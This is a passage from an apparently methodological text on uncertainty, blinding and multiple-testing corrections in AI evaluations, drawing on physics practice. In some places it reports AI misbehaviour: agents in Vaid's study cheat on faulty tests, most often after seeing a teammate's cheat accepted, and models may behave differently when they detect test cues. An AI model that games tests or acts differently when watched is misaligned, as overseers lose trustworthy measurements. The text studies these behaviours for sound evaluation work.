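Psychologists have used a similar method, *generalisability theory*, for tests marked by people since the 1970s. They first run a pilot study (a *G-study*) to estimate how much scores vary between questions, markers and occasions. They then use those estimates in a *D-study* to predict the uncertainty of other designs, such as one with more markers and fewer questions. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, teaches both kinds of study for AI measurement.

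Messing adapts the theory to language models under the name *total evaluation error*. The starting point is a mixed model, in which a single score is the sum of an average and several deviations from it:

score = μ + *I* + *P* + *T* + *J* + *IP* + *IT* + *PT* + *IJ* + *PJ* + *e* + *r*.

The average is μ. The next four letters stand for the effects of the item, the wording of the prompt, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are) and the judge. Pairs of letters are interactions. *IJ*, for instance, is large if one judge is strict about medical advice and another about insults. The term *e* covers more complicated combinations, and *r* is the variation between identical runs. For agents, Messing counts a different harness as a different prompt.

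A pilot study with several items, wordings and judges gives the variance σ² of each term. For a planned evaluation with *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* runs, all at one temperature, the projected variance of the average score is

[σ²(*I*) + σ²(*IT*)]/*N* + [σ²(*P*) + σ²(*PT*)]/*V* + σ²(*J*)/*M* + σ²(*IP*)/*NV* + σ²(*IJ*)/*NM* + σ²(*PJ*)/*VM* + σ²(*e*)/*NVM* + σ²(*r*)/*NVMR*.

The terms for wording, for judges and for their interaction are not divided by the number of items, *N*. With one judge and one wording, these three terms stay at full size whether the test has 100 items or 100,000. The usual standard error leaves them out, so it becomes too small in large tests.

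Messing broke down the variance in scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses from four models and a panel of three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The average effect of the grading prompt's wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how the judges reacted to the same change of wording accounted for 12.4%. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ in general. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the combined share of the judge-related terms ranged from 68% to 83%, so no single judge produced the pattern.

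In this test and in one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's, so the corrected error bars were about two to three times as wide. For AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the original cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

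The balance is different for MMLU, the multiple-choice test, which needs no judge. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for only 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which did not ask for a letter as the answer, because many responses to it were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%, so evaluators need to choose the acceptable wordings before they can estimate how much wording matters.

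On Chatbot Arena, Messing's intervals contained the target at least 95% of the time, while the usual intervals contained it 78% of the time with 2,000 matches. Messing's intervals were wider than this test required because they allow for new judges and wordings, whereas the target was an average over a fixed set.

The choice of measurand matters in the same way for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Messing analysed 22,198 trials of 17 models in six harnesses, and the intervals overlap for all 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Some models did relatively better in one harness than in another, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Someone who wants to know which model is better in general has to include this variation in the uncertainty budget. A company that has already chosen its harness can leave it out, because its measurand is the score in that harness.

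### Sharing the work among several judges

Running every judge on every response is expensive. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose assigning the responses to the judges in turn. Each response gets only one verdict, so the cost is the same as with one judge. Each judge scores an equal share, so the stricter judges offset the more lenient ones.

In their formula, a benchmark has *n* scenarios with *m* responses to each, and *K* judges from a panel of *T* score every response. The variance of the average score is

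σ²(scenario)/*n* + σ²(response)/*nm* + σ²(residual)/*nmK* + [σ²(judge)/*K*] × (*T* − *K*)/(*T* − 1).

As in Messing's formula, adding scenarios does not change the judge term. Unlike Messing's, this judge term falls to zero when the evaluators use the whole panel, because Zhu and colleagues define the correct score as the panel's average.

They tested the method with five models that also judged one another. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions scored from 1 to 10, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance when one judge scored one response to each question. Their estimates for GPT-5.2 imply a standard error of 0.60 points with one randomly chosen judge, which ten times as many questions would reduce only to 0.58. Qwen 2.5 7B's own scores placed it joint first, although the panel as a whole ranked it last.

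With five verdicts per question, a single judge chose a different winner from the panel's in 51% of random subsamples. This fell to 20% when judges took turns scoring different responses. It was 27% when all five judges scored the same response, because there were fewer different responses to average over. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, a single judge chose a different winner 20% of the time, while every method with several judges chose the panel's winner each time.

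This method would suit the invented evaluation because each template has five variants, so five judges could each score one variant of every template. The evaluators would then have to calibrate all five judges against human labels.

Calibration would still be necessary because both methods measure only consistency. If all five judges accepted misleading but technically true answers as honest, their agreement would make the judge term small, but the measured deception rate would be too low. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the whole panel remains in its average. Messing likewise leaves the correctness of judges, and the choice of what to test, to outside evidence. For example, a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete results. The GUM requires a budget to include the uncertainty of corrections for such biases as well as random scatter.

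### The budget for the deception rate

The measurement model for the invented evaluation starts with the correction for the judge's mistakes and adds two further terms:

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + *w* + *a*.

As before, *p* is the flagged rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The first part gives 10.5%. The term *a* is the correction for test cues, which the evaluators judged to be 3.0 points with a standard uncertainty of 1.7.

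The term *w* accounts for the effect of wording. All 500 scenarios open with the same paragraph about the shop, so the evaluators cannot estimate its effect by comparing variants. In a pilot study, they rewrite this paragraph in six equivalent ways. After they allow for sampling noise, the corrected deception rate varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. They have no reason to think that the original paragraph gives an unusually high or low rate, so they set *w* to zero with an uncertainty of 2.0 points.

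| Source | Evaluation | Uncertainty of input (points) | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of scenarios | Type A | 2.06 | 1.32 | 2.70 |
| Judge's sensitivity | Type A | 4.0 | −0.14 | 0.55 |
| Judge's specificity | Type A | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Prompt wording | Type A | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Evaluation awareness | Type B | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| **Combined** | | | | **4.0** |

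The corrected deception rate is 13.5%, with a combined standard uncertainty of 4.0 points. NIST notes that health and safety applications often require an expanded uncertainty, which here is ±8.0 points at *k* = 2. The resulting interval runs from 5.5% to 21.5%, twice as wide as the one that accounted only for scenario sampling. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the true rate has slightly more than a one in three chance of being above the developer's 15% limit.

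The sensitivity coefficients show that new human labels should go mainly to honest responses. The evaluators know the judge's specificity about four times as precisely as its sensitivity, yet specificity contributes twice as much to the total uncertainty. Most responses are honest, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them.

Using 1,000 templates instead of 100, and therefore 5,000 scenarios, would reduce the sampling line from 2.70 to 0.85 points, but the total only from 4.0 to 3.1. Dividing the original 500 scenarios equally among four versions of the opening paragraph would halve the wording line and reduce the total to 3.6, with almost no extra work.

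The total of 4.0 assumes that the five errors are independent. This is reasonable for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, since the panel estimated them from different responses. It's more doubtful for wording and awareness, because an oddly written opening paragraph may itself be a cue. If those two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the covariance term would raise the total to 4.4.

Covariance can also reduce uncertainty when evaluators compare two models. With the old calibration, the retrained model had a corrected rate of 6.6%, 3.9 points lower than before. Errors from wording and cues cancel in the difference if they affect both models equally, but if the effects are unrelated, they add an uncertainty of 3.7 points, almost as large as the improvement. Evaluators should not assume that the errors cancel, since peralice found that the same added sentence had a much larger effect on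 one Claude model than on its predecessor.

The table also has no line for disagreement about what counts as deception. In the earlier example, switching to a second human panel changed the corrected rate by 2.0 points. Adding an uncertainty of that size would raise the total to 4.5. The evaluators could instead define the measurand by the first panel's standard, which would remove the need for this line but make the result less general. JCGM warns that leaving out an important source of uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions about whether something meets a limit.

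An uncertainty budget can include only the sources of error that someone has thought of. Bokulich and Parker point out that OPERA's physicists had a careful budget for the measurement that appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, with a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 ns. A loose cable, which was not in the budget, caused a delay about ten times as large.

### How much of a budget an evaluation needs

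The philosophers of science Bokulich and Parker think the GUM demands too much when it calls for corrections for all known effects, which many users of scientific data don't need and which could slow research considerably. They also think it demands too little, because it doesn't specify how accurately a scientist must estimate each line of a budget, and some uses require great accuracy. They would judge a budget by whether it is adequate for its purpose. For instance, suppose researchers want to know whether more than 9 inches of rain fell in a month, and the largest uncertainty by far comes from rain that the wind blew past the gauge. If that uncertainty is too small to change the answer, they can stop working on the budget.

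By this standard, the invented evaluation would need only a rough budget if the developer's limit were 50%. With a limit of 15%, the evaluators have to estimate the large entries in the budget carefully, but they can ignore any source of uncertainty that contributes only a tenth of a point. JCGM's introduction to the GUM in places similarly recommends balancing effort against outcome and using enough rigour to satisfy the recipient. Bokulich and Parker acknowledge such passages but consider them inconsistent with the demand to correct for everything known.

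Their proposal is harder to apply when a result has many users. An evaluator may only want to know whether retraining helped, but once the rate is public, a journalist may compare it with another company's and a regulator with a legal limit. A budget without an awareness line might be adequate for the evaluator but mislead the regulator. Publishing each line separately, as the muon physicists did, lets later users add whatever their purpose requires.

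Bokulich and Parker's main example suggests that a budget can start small. The example is GISTEMP, NASA's record of global temperatures since 1880. An early estimate of its uncertainty was rough and covered only sampling, much like the error bars in many AI evaluations today. A 2019 analysis added other important sources but did not account for errors that persist from year to year. The researchers checked that the omission made little difference to the chance that a given year was the warmest on record, and warned that it could matter for other uses. Their latest version, a set of 200 plausible temperature histories, includes those persistent errors.

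Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue that a measurement requires an *uncertainty inquiry*, which investigates what could have changed the result, but doesn't require a numerical uncertainty. They call a report of the inquiry's findings, in words or numbers, an *uncertainty assessment*, and a numerical assessment an *uncertainty estimate*.

Beauchemin and Staley draw their evidence from early measurements of the speed of light. In 1849, Hippolyte Fizeau sent light between the teeth of a spinning wheel to a distant mirror and calculated its travel time from the wheel speed at which the next tooth blocked the returning light. He varied the wheel's speed, the distance and the optical aperture, and averaged 28 measurements, but gave no uncertainty. Alfred Cornu repeated the experiment in the 1870s and reported 300,400 ± 300 km/s. Cornu spent 75 pages on errors of the method alone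 but did not add up their contributions. He argued that each error was small enough to be consistent with the 0.1% precision he had aimed for, and reported that precision as the ±300. Beauchemin and Staley conclude that both physicists did comparable work to make their results useful to others.

The awareness line in the deception budget is open to the same objection. Its 1.7 points come from a range that the evaluators chose by judgement, and the decimal place may make the figure look like a measurement. Readers would learn more from a written account of which cues the evaluators looked for, what they tried and which way the bias probably runs. But a developer with a 15% limit has to decide whether 13.5% is safely below it, and a written account alone cannot be combined with the other four lines. Beauchemin and Staley themselves accept that numbers allow finer distinctions, and that it would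 not have been sensible to fix the speed of light as a constant in 1983 without them.

Stating uncertainty as a number also makes it easier to discover that an inquiry missed something. The modern value is 299,792 km/s, which is below Cornu's by about 600 km/s, or twice his stated uncertainty. Fizeau's report can't be checked this way. If evaluators publish a correction of 3.0 ± 1.7 points for test cues, and a later experiment without the cues finds an effect of 8 points, other evaluators will know that the original range was too narrow.

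## Blind analysis and sealed tests

When the evaluators in the invented case estimated the effect of test cues, they already knew that the judge had flagged 12.0% of the responses and that the developer's limit was 15%. They chose a range of 0 to 6 percentage points, but −3 to 6 would have been about as easy to defend. The second range would lower the corrected deception rate from 13.5% to 12.0%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit from about 35% to about 25%. Evaluators who hoped the model would pass might find the second range more convincing without realising why. Physicists guard against this with *blind analysis*, settling every choice in the analysis before they can see the result.

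### How expectations get into a result

Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines *experimenter's bias* as an unintended influence that pushes a measurement towards earlier results or theoretical expectations. Nobody can estimate its size, so physicists cannot include it in an uncertainty budget and can only try to prevent it.

Bias can enter a measurement through the choice of data. Physicists apply selection rules, called *cuts*, to separate interesting events from background, and often many settings of a cut would be equally good. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, calculate how little bias it takes to create a false signal. Suppose physicists start with 2,500 background events and apply ten cuts that each keep 90% of them. About 870 events remain, give or take 30 by chance. If the physicists adjust the cuts while watching the region where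 they hope to find a new particle, and each cut keeps 1% more events there than it should, the ten cuts add about 90 events. That is an excess of three standard deviations without any new particle. Klein and Roodman add that an average bias of 1% per cut is not easy to reach in practice.

They think bias most often enters through the decision to stop looking for mistakes. Physicists whose answer disagrees with the accepted value look for mistakes and often find some, but they have less reason to look when the answer agrees, even though the analysis may contain just as many.

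Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 were about 17 km/s too low, although the physicists had used different techniques. A later review of their errors suggested that they had kept looking for mistakes until their results were close to the accepted value, and then stopped.

Klein and Roodman also looked at the history of four quantities in particle physics, including the lifetime of the neutron. They calculated χ² (chi-squared), the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and a reference value, with each distance measured in units of the stated uncertainty. If the reference value and the uncertainties are right, χ² should be close to the number of independent measurements, which was about 83. It was 131 using the average published at the time of each measurement and 250 using the 2004 average, so the measurements were closer to the values accepted at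 the time than to the best later ones.

Roodman gives an example of results that agree too well. Measurements of the ratio between two B meson lifetimes had a χ² of 4.5, where about 13 would be expected, and agreement this close would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time.

Klein and Roodman acknowledge that the evidence for bias is circumstantial. They selected the four quantities and warn that the selection is itself biased. Physicists who share a faulty technique will also agree with one another, and overstated uncertainties would explain the B meson results equally well.

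### Methods of blinding

In 1932, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked the machinist who built the apparatus to choose an angle close to, but not exactly, 340°. Without the exact value, Dunnington could take data, work out corrections and look for errors, but could not calculate the final ratio. He measured the angle accurately only when he was ready to publish.

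The muon experiments have used the same idea. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, one group analysed the muons' frequency and another the magnetic field. Each group added its own secret number so that the groups could talk without revealing the answer. At Fermilab, people outside the collaboration set the experiment's clock slightly off its nominal frequency and kept the exact setting secret. The physicists could measure how far the muons' magnetic axes turned per tick of the clock, but could not convert this into turns per second until they had finished the analysis.

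Most modern experiments have too many known parameters for one hidden piece of hardware to be enough, so physicists hide the answer in software. The simplest method is the *hidden offset*. KTeV, an experiment that measured a small difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter, programmed its computers to display

hidden result = *s* × true result + *C*,

where *s* was either 1 or −1 and *C* was a random number. The physicists knew neither. They could see whether a new correction changed the result, and by how much, but the unknown sign concealed whether the change was upwards or downwards. The typical size of *C* was at least thirty times the precision that KTeV was aiming for, so the displayed number revealed almost nothing. The collaboration removed the offset one week before announcing the result.

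A *hidden signal region* suits searches for rare events. The E791 experiment at Brookhaven looked for a kaon, a short-lived particle, decaying into a muon and an electron, which the standard theory did not predict. Any such decays would appear in a small region on a plot of two measured quantities. The physicists hid a rectangle containing that region and chose their cuts using events outside it. They opened the rectangle only after fixing the cuts, found nothing inside, and published an upper limit on how often the decay happens. Klein and Roodman advise making the hidden area somewhat larger than the region of interest and predicting the background inside it before opening it.

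A plot can reveal a result even when the final number is kept secret. The BABAR experiment compared how B mesons and their antiparticles decay over time, and anyone who plotted the two separately could have seen the difference. The physicists therefore reversed the time axis for one of the two kinds and shifted the zero point by a secret amount. This hid the difference but still let them check the data for faults. In later rounds they simply combined both kinds in one plot.

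Adding a hidden offset to a count does not conceal it, because anyone can count the events again. Physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada instead mixed an unknown number of look-alike events into their data and removed an unknown fraction, between 20% and 40%, of all events. When they undid both changes, their result agreed well with their earlier measurement.

### Golub's objections

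Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that blinding may address a problem that physicists do not have. The jumps in Klein and Roodman's four histories coincide with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that new techniques rather than bias caused them. Golub also argues that blinding makes it harder to find systematic errors and notice surprises. KTeV, for example, had to reveal the sign *s* early because it could not evaluate its systematic errors properly without knowing it.

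Golub's example of a missed surprise comes from Klein and Roodman's own review. The physicist Burton Richter recalled a search for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had reported that it happened at most about once in a million pion decays, so Richter's team concentrated on reducing background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen it about once in 10,000 decays. Richter looked in the right part of the data and found a signal that the team could have seen on the first day.

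Golub is right that the historical evidence for blinding is weak, but the examples of blinding doing harm are not much stronger. Richter's team had trusted an earlier result, and blinding is meant to counter that kind of expectation. Klein and Roodman reply that the team would not have missed so large a signal if they had explored part of the data openly. KTeV revealed the sign but kept the offset hidden, so the final value stayed secret. Golub also says that physicists should rely on good character, but character does little to correct a bias people don't know they have.

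*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (Lyons, 2016) describes a case in which blinding may have mattered. One group had claimed to find free quarks, and Luis Alvarez noticed that its analysis involved several corrections and decisions about which runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks. Lyons says a blind analysis usually takes longer. Klein and Roodman attribute the delay in their examples to more careful checking before the result is revealed, so the extra time also has a benefit.

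Blinding protects only against the influence of the analysts' expectations. It would not have revealed the loose cable at OPERA, and physicists who analyse data blind still need calibration and an uncertainty budget.

### Hiding the test from developers

AI evaluators also speak of blind and double-blind tests, but they may be hiding different things from different people.

| Hidden information | Who cannot see it | What it prevents |
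|---|---|---|
| Test items | The developer and its models | Training on the items |
| Final items | The evaluators, while they tune the test | Fitting the test to its own items |
| The model's name, or the experimental condition | The grader | Verdicts that favour one model or condition |
| Results | The analysts | Choices that favour a desired answer |

The last row is the closest to blind analysis in physics, but most of the recent publicity has been about the first.

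In a July 2026 road map, NIST (2026) describes its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. Outside experts contribute datasets that nobody else can access, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests on its own infrastructure. NIST says it will publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* lists the test subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and reports NIST's warning that scores on so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere.

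Developers of the most valuable models are reluctant to hand them over to evaluators, but if evaluators use the developer's servers, the developer can see the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test by Google DeepMind and several partners that avoids both problems. It uses a *secure enclave*, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The processor also produces a signed fingerprint of its software, which lets both sides check what will run before they send anything.

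*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot in detail. Google DeepMind sent the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to the enclave. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, sent prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and its staff graded the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. A similar trial in 2024 had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2 (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

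AVERI still had to trust Google in some respects, because it could not inspect all the code that ran the model and Google's own services verified the processor's fingerprint. Trask and colleagues do not report how Gemini scored, so the pilot shows only that the method works.

In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the clinicians know who is receiving which treatment. In AVERI's pilot, the graders knew which model they were testing. The pilot protected the prompts and the weights, but it did not protect the grading or the analysis from the evaluators' expectations.

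A disadvantage of sealed items is that outsiders cannot read them to find faults. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them. Whoever holds sealed items therefore has to audit them thoroughly.

### Hiding items and labels from evaluators

Machine-learning researchers traditionally split their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, use the second to choose between settings, and use the third once, for the final score. Evaluators need a similar split because they adjust their tests too. They rewrite confusing scenarios, repair the harness and edit the judge's instructions, and any of these can raise or lower the score.

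If the evaluators in the invented case had tried all six versions of the opening paragraph on the final scenarios and kept the one with the lowest rate, their result would have been about 2.5 points too low on average. The uncertainty budget allows 2.0 points for wording, but this assumes they chose the paragraph without regard to the result.

LIGO physicists used a split of this kind in a search for bursts of gravitational waves. They developed the analysis on 10% of the data and then left that part out of the final result. Klein and Roodman note that this works only if the two parts are alike, so physicists should choose the first part at random, in whole blocks when neighbouring events are related.

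In the deception evaluation, the blocks are the templates. If the evaluators tuned the harness on one variant of the mishandled-order story and kept another variant for the final test, they would already know much of the final test. They could write 20 extra templates for tuning, use the panel's 500 labelled responses to calibrate the judge, and leave the 100 main templates untouched until the end. Taking the 20 from the existing 100 would save work but raise the standard error from 2.06 to about 2.3 points.

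Hiding labels from graders is easier. VentureBeat reports that the research company Prolific uses blind testing in HUMAINE, a benchmark in which members of the public compare AI models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used blind grading to study cheating among AI agents. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest, in shuffled order and with the experimental condition hidden. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were correct. Vaid then revised the program, and at least 99.4% were correct in the next six experiments.

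A grader may recognise a model by its style even when its name has been removed. Evaluators can test for this by asking graders to guess which of two models wrote each response. If the graders guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

### Preregistration

A researcher who *preregisters* a study records the hypothesis, the sample size and the analysis before collecting any data, and so cannot adjust the analysis to suit the result.

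Vaid preregistered 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome and the analysis code, and predicted a range for each result. Later amendments include a date and a reason. Each agent received a programming problem and instructions not to cheat. One of the problem's tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

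Vaid planned the pooled analysis after the experiments but before running it. Seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 under the main method and by 63 under a second. The effect is very large either way, but its size depends heavily on the choice of method, which the original protocols did not cover. Vaid stored the protocols in the project's own repository and plans to release them with the published article, so readers cannot yet check the dates.

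Preregistration is less convincing when the model already exists, since a researcher could try many prompts in private and then register the one that worked. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after registration.

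Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers, using 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. In one task, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, when the true share was presumably zero. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, across 100 pairs with no real trend. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if it put the share of AI-written reviews at 3% or more, or favoured the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

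| Task | Manipulations that succeeded on one model | Of these, failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

They also registered the experiment itself in March 2026. Of the 7 manipulations that had worked on the previous model, 6 failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 49% to 97%.

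In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) passed the 53% threshold. Of those 44, 27% passed again on the next model, so a researcher who had tuned a prompt on the old model gained almost nothing on the new one. Many of the passes were probably noise, since a statistically significant result would have required 59%. In the review task, 12% of all combinations passed, but 26% of the successful manipulations passed again, so some tricks did carry over. The protocol therefore weakens this kind of manipulation but doesn't eliminate it.

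The median wait for a new model was about ten days. A developer who needs to know whether a specific model is safe cannot test the next one instead, but the evaluators can finalise and register their test before they get access to that model. Registering a test in advance is harder when it measures dangerous abilities, because a new model may need a different harness to perform at its best. The evaluators would then have to register how much tuning they will do, and tune on items that are not in the test.

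### Reading transcripts without seeing the result

The most serious objection to blinding in AI evaluation is that evaluators have to read transcripts to discover cheating, crashed software and impossible tasks. They cannot register in advance how they will handle a fault nobody has imagined. Klein and Roodman concede that none of their methods works when people select events by inspecting them individually.

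Blinding is meant to keep the result from influencing the analysis, and people can examine much of the data without learning the result. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts from the invented evaluation will see about six deceptive responses. The reviewer could use these to estimate the deception rate, but the standard error would be 4.6 percentage points, too large to show whether the model meets the 15% limit. A reviewer who does not know which model wrote each response also cannot tell whether retraining helped.

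Physicists can reveal their data in stages as well. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (Bernauer, Cline and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team does this in MUSE, an experiment that measures how particles scatter off protons. Physicists disagree about the radius of the proton, so the team has reason to fear bias. Its software hides a secret share of the events, and two of three key holders must agree before anyone can restore them. The team plans to reveal the data on pion scattering first, since that is not in dispute, and to correct any faults it finds before revealing the data for the proton's radius. If a fault appears after that, the team can correct it while leaving the rest of the analysis unchanged.

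AI evaluators have data that could serve the same purpose as the pions. They can first reveal the results for an unchanged reference model and for control scenarios in which the shop's assistant has nothing to hide. These results would probably expose a broken harness or a judge that flags deception too readily, before anyone sees the new model's deception rate. These checks would miss faults that affect only the new model, so evaluators would still need to read some of its transcripts.

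### A protocol for the deception evaluation

The evaluators in the invented case could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before receiving the model, they register the definition of deception, the formula for the corrected rate, the method for the interval and the rules for excluding faulty scenarios. They also register the range for the effect of test cues.
2. They tune the harness and the judge's instructions on the 20 extra templates.
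3. A colleague who takes no part in the analysis runs the 500 final scenarios and replaces a secret number of the responses, between 0 and 100, with deceptive ones from a model trained to lie. The colleague keeps a list of the replacements.
4. Reviewers read a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdicts. They report faults, and the evaluators apply the exclusion rules.
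5. The evaluators examine the reference model and the control scenarios, and correct any problems.
6. Two of three key holders agree to reveal the result. The colleague restores the original responses, and the evaluators run the registered analysis.

The third step works like the extra events at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory. Suppose the colleague replaces 40 responses. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the judge flags about 32 of these and 55 of the remaining 460, so the analysts see 87 flags, or 17.4%. Since they don't know how many responses were replaced, the real flagged rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%. They can still check whether the software counts correctly and whether a template gives strange results.

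Most of this takes little effort. A script can choose the replacements and encrypt the list, and a small team could do without key holders. Registering the range for test cues takes only a few minutes and protects the part of the budget that depends most on judgement.

The evaluators may still find a fault after revealing the result. Lyons describes an unwritten rule in physics that nothing should change after this point, unless people would think it stupid not to change it. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, provided that the physicists explain what they changed after unblinding. If the evaluators discovered that the harness had cut off the customer's message in three templates, they would remove the 15 affected responses. If the judge had flagged 4 of these, the flagged rate would fall from 12.0% to 11.5%, and the evaluators would publish both figures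 with the reason for the change.

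## Correcting for the number of results searched

If a developer tests 50 behaviours, or a leaderboard ranks 173 models, the most striking result is probably partly luck, even if the evaluators registered every analysis in advance. Particle physicists have the same problem when they look for a particle without knowing its mass, and they correct for the number of places they searched.

### Local and global p-values

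Physicists can work out the mass of a short-lived particle from the particles it decays into. If they plot the masses from many collisions, a new particle should appear as a bump on a smooth background. The *p-value* of a bump is the probability that the background alone would produce an excess at least as large. When theory doesn't predict the mass, physicists slide the expected bump shape along the range and note where it fits best. The *local* p-value is the chance of such an excess at that one mass, and the *global* p-value is the chance of one anywhere in the range. The *trials factor* is the global p-value divided by the local one.

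Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, give an example with simulated data that contained no new particle. The largest bump had a local p-value of about 2%, but the chance of a bump that large appearing somewhere in the range was about 65%.

The trials factor is often much smaller than the number of masses tested. In the same simulation, Grosso and colleagues tested 350 masses, but the trials factor for a bump of about three standard deviations was about 50, because tests at neighbouring masses use many of the same events. As a rough guide, the factor is the width of the mass range searched divided by the width of the expected bump. In the invented deception evaluation, five variants of one template would likewise give fewer than five independent chances of a false alarm.

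Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at five standard deviations (5σ), a level that background alone would exceed about once in 3.5 million tries. Arthur Rosenfeld argued for such a threshold in 1968. He estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough to yield several chance fluctuations of 4σ every year but only one of 5σ every 35 years. Luis Alvarez described a computer program that hid an experimenter's real plot among a hundred plots simulated without any particle. The first person to use it picked out two simulated plots as significant and dismissed the real one.

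When ATLAS, a detector at CERN, found the Higgs boson in 2012, the local significance was 5.9σ. The search had covered a wide range of masses, with a trials factor of about 100, so the global significance was 5.1σ. Physicists still apply the 5σ threshold to the local value, although the global value of a result that meets it can be as low as 3σ or 4σ. Grosso and colleagues recommend applying the threshold to the global value instead.

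Even the global value depends on which searches count as "elsewhere". A student might count only the masses in one plot, while the head of a laboratory might count every analysis done there. No one formally corrects for a whole laboratory's output, but the strict threshold partly makes up for that. Grosso and colleagues ask physicists to state what they searched, so that readers can judge whether the correction covers enough.

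### Testing many behaviours

Suppose evaluators test a model for 50 undesirable behaviours and report any that are significantly more common than in the previous model. Each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39, or about 39%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable overall risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 50 behaviours below 5%, the evaluators would require a p-value below 0.1% for each one. The correction works even if the tests are related, but it misses many real changes.

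The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The evaluators sort the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.1%. They then report the behaviour with that p-value and all those ranked before it. This limits the average share of false alarms among the reported behaviours to 5% if the tests are independent or positively related.

Grosso and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated search of 50 groups of events, 10 of which contained a real signal. An uncorrected threshold of 5% produced at least one false alarm 85% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4% but found only 3.4 of the 10 signals on average. Benjamini–Hochberg found 4.9, and about 4% of its findings were false. Benjamini–Hochberg would suit evaluators deciding which behaviours to investigate further, while the stricter Bonferroni correction would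 suit a public claim that a model has become worse.

Safety claims need a correction too. Physicists don't apply a trials factor when they rule out a particle at each of many masses, because the particle can have only one mass and so at most one exclusion can be wrong. But a model can have all 50 behaviours at once, so more than one limit can be wrong. If a developer gives a 95% upper limit for the rate of each behaviour, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one true rate is above its limit is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. To be 95% confident in all 50 limits together, the developer would need to calculate each at 99.9% confidence.

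### The best of many prompts

Choosing the highest of several scores also exaggerates its size. If *K* prompts are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score is too high by an average of

E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)] × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and the first factor is the average maximum of *K* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 draws this factor is 1.87, so if σ is 2 points, the best of 20 prompts will score about 3.7 points above the mean, on average, by chance.

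| Number of prompts | Average maximum | Gain if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

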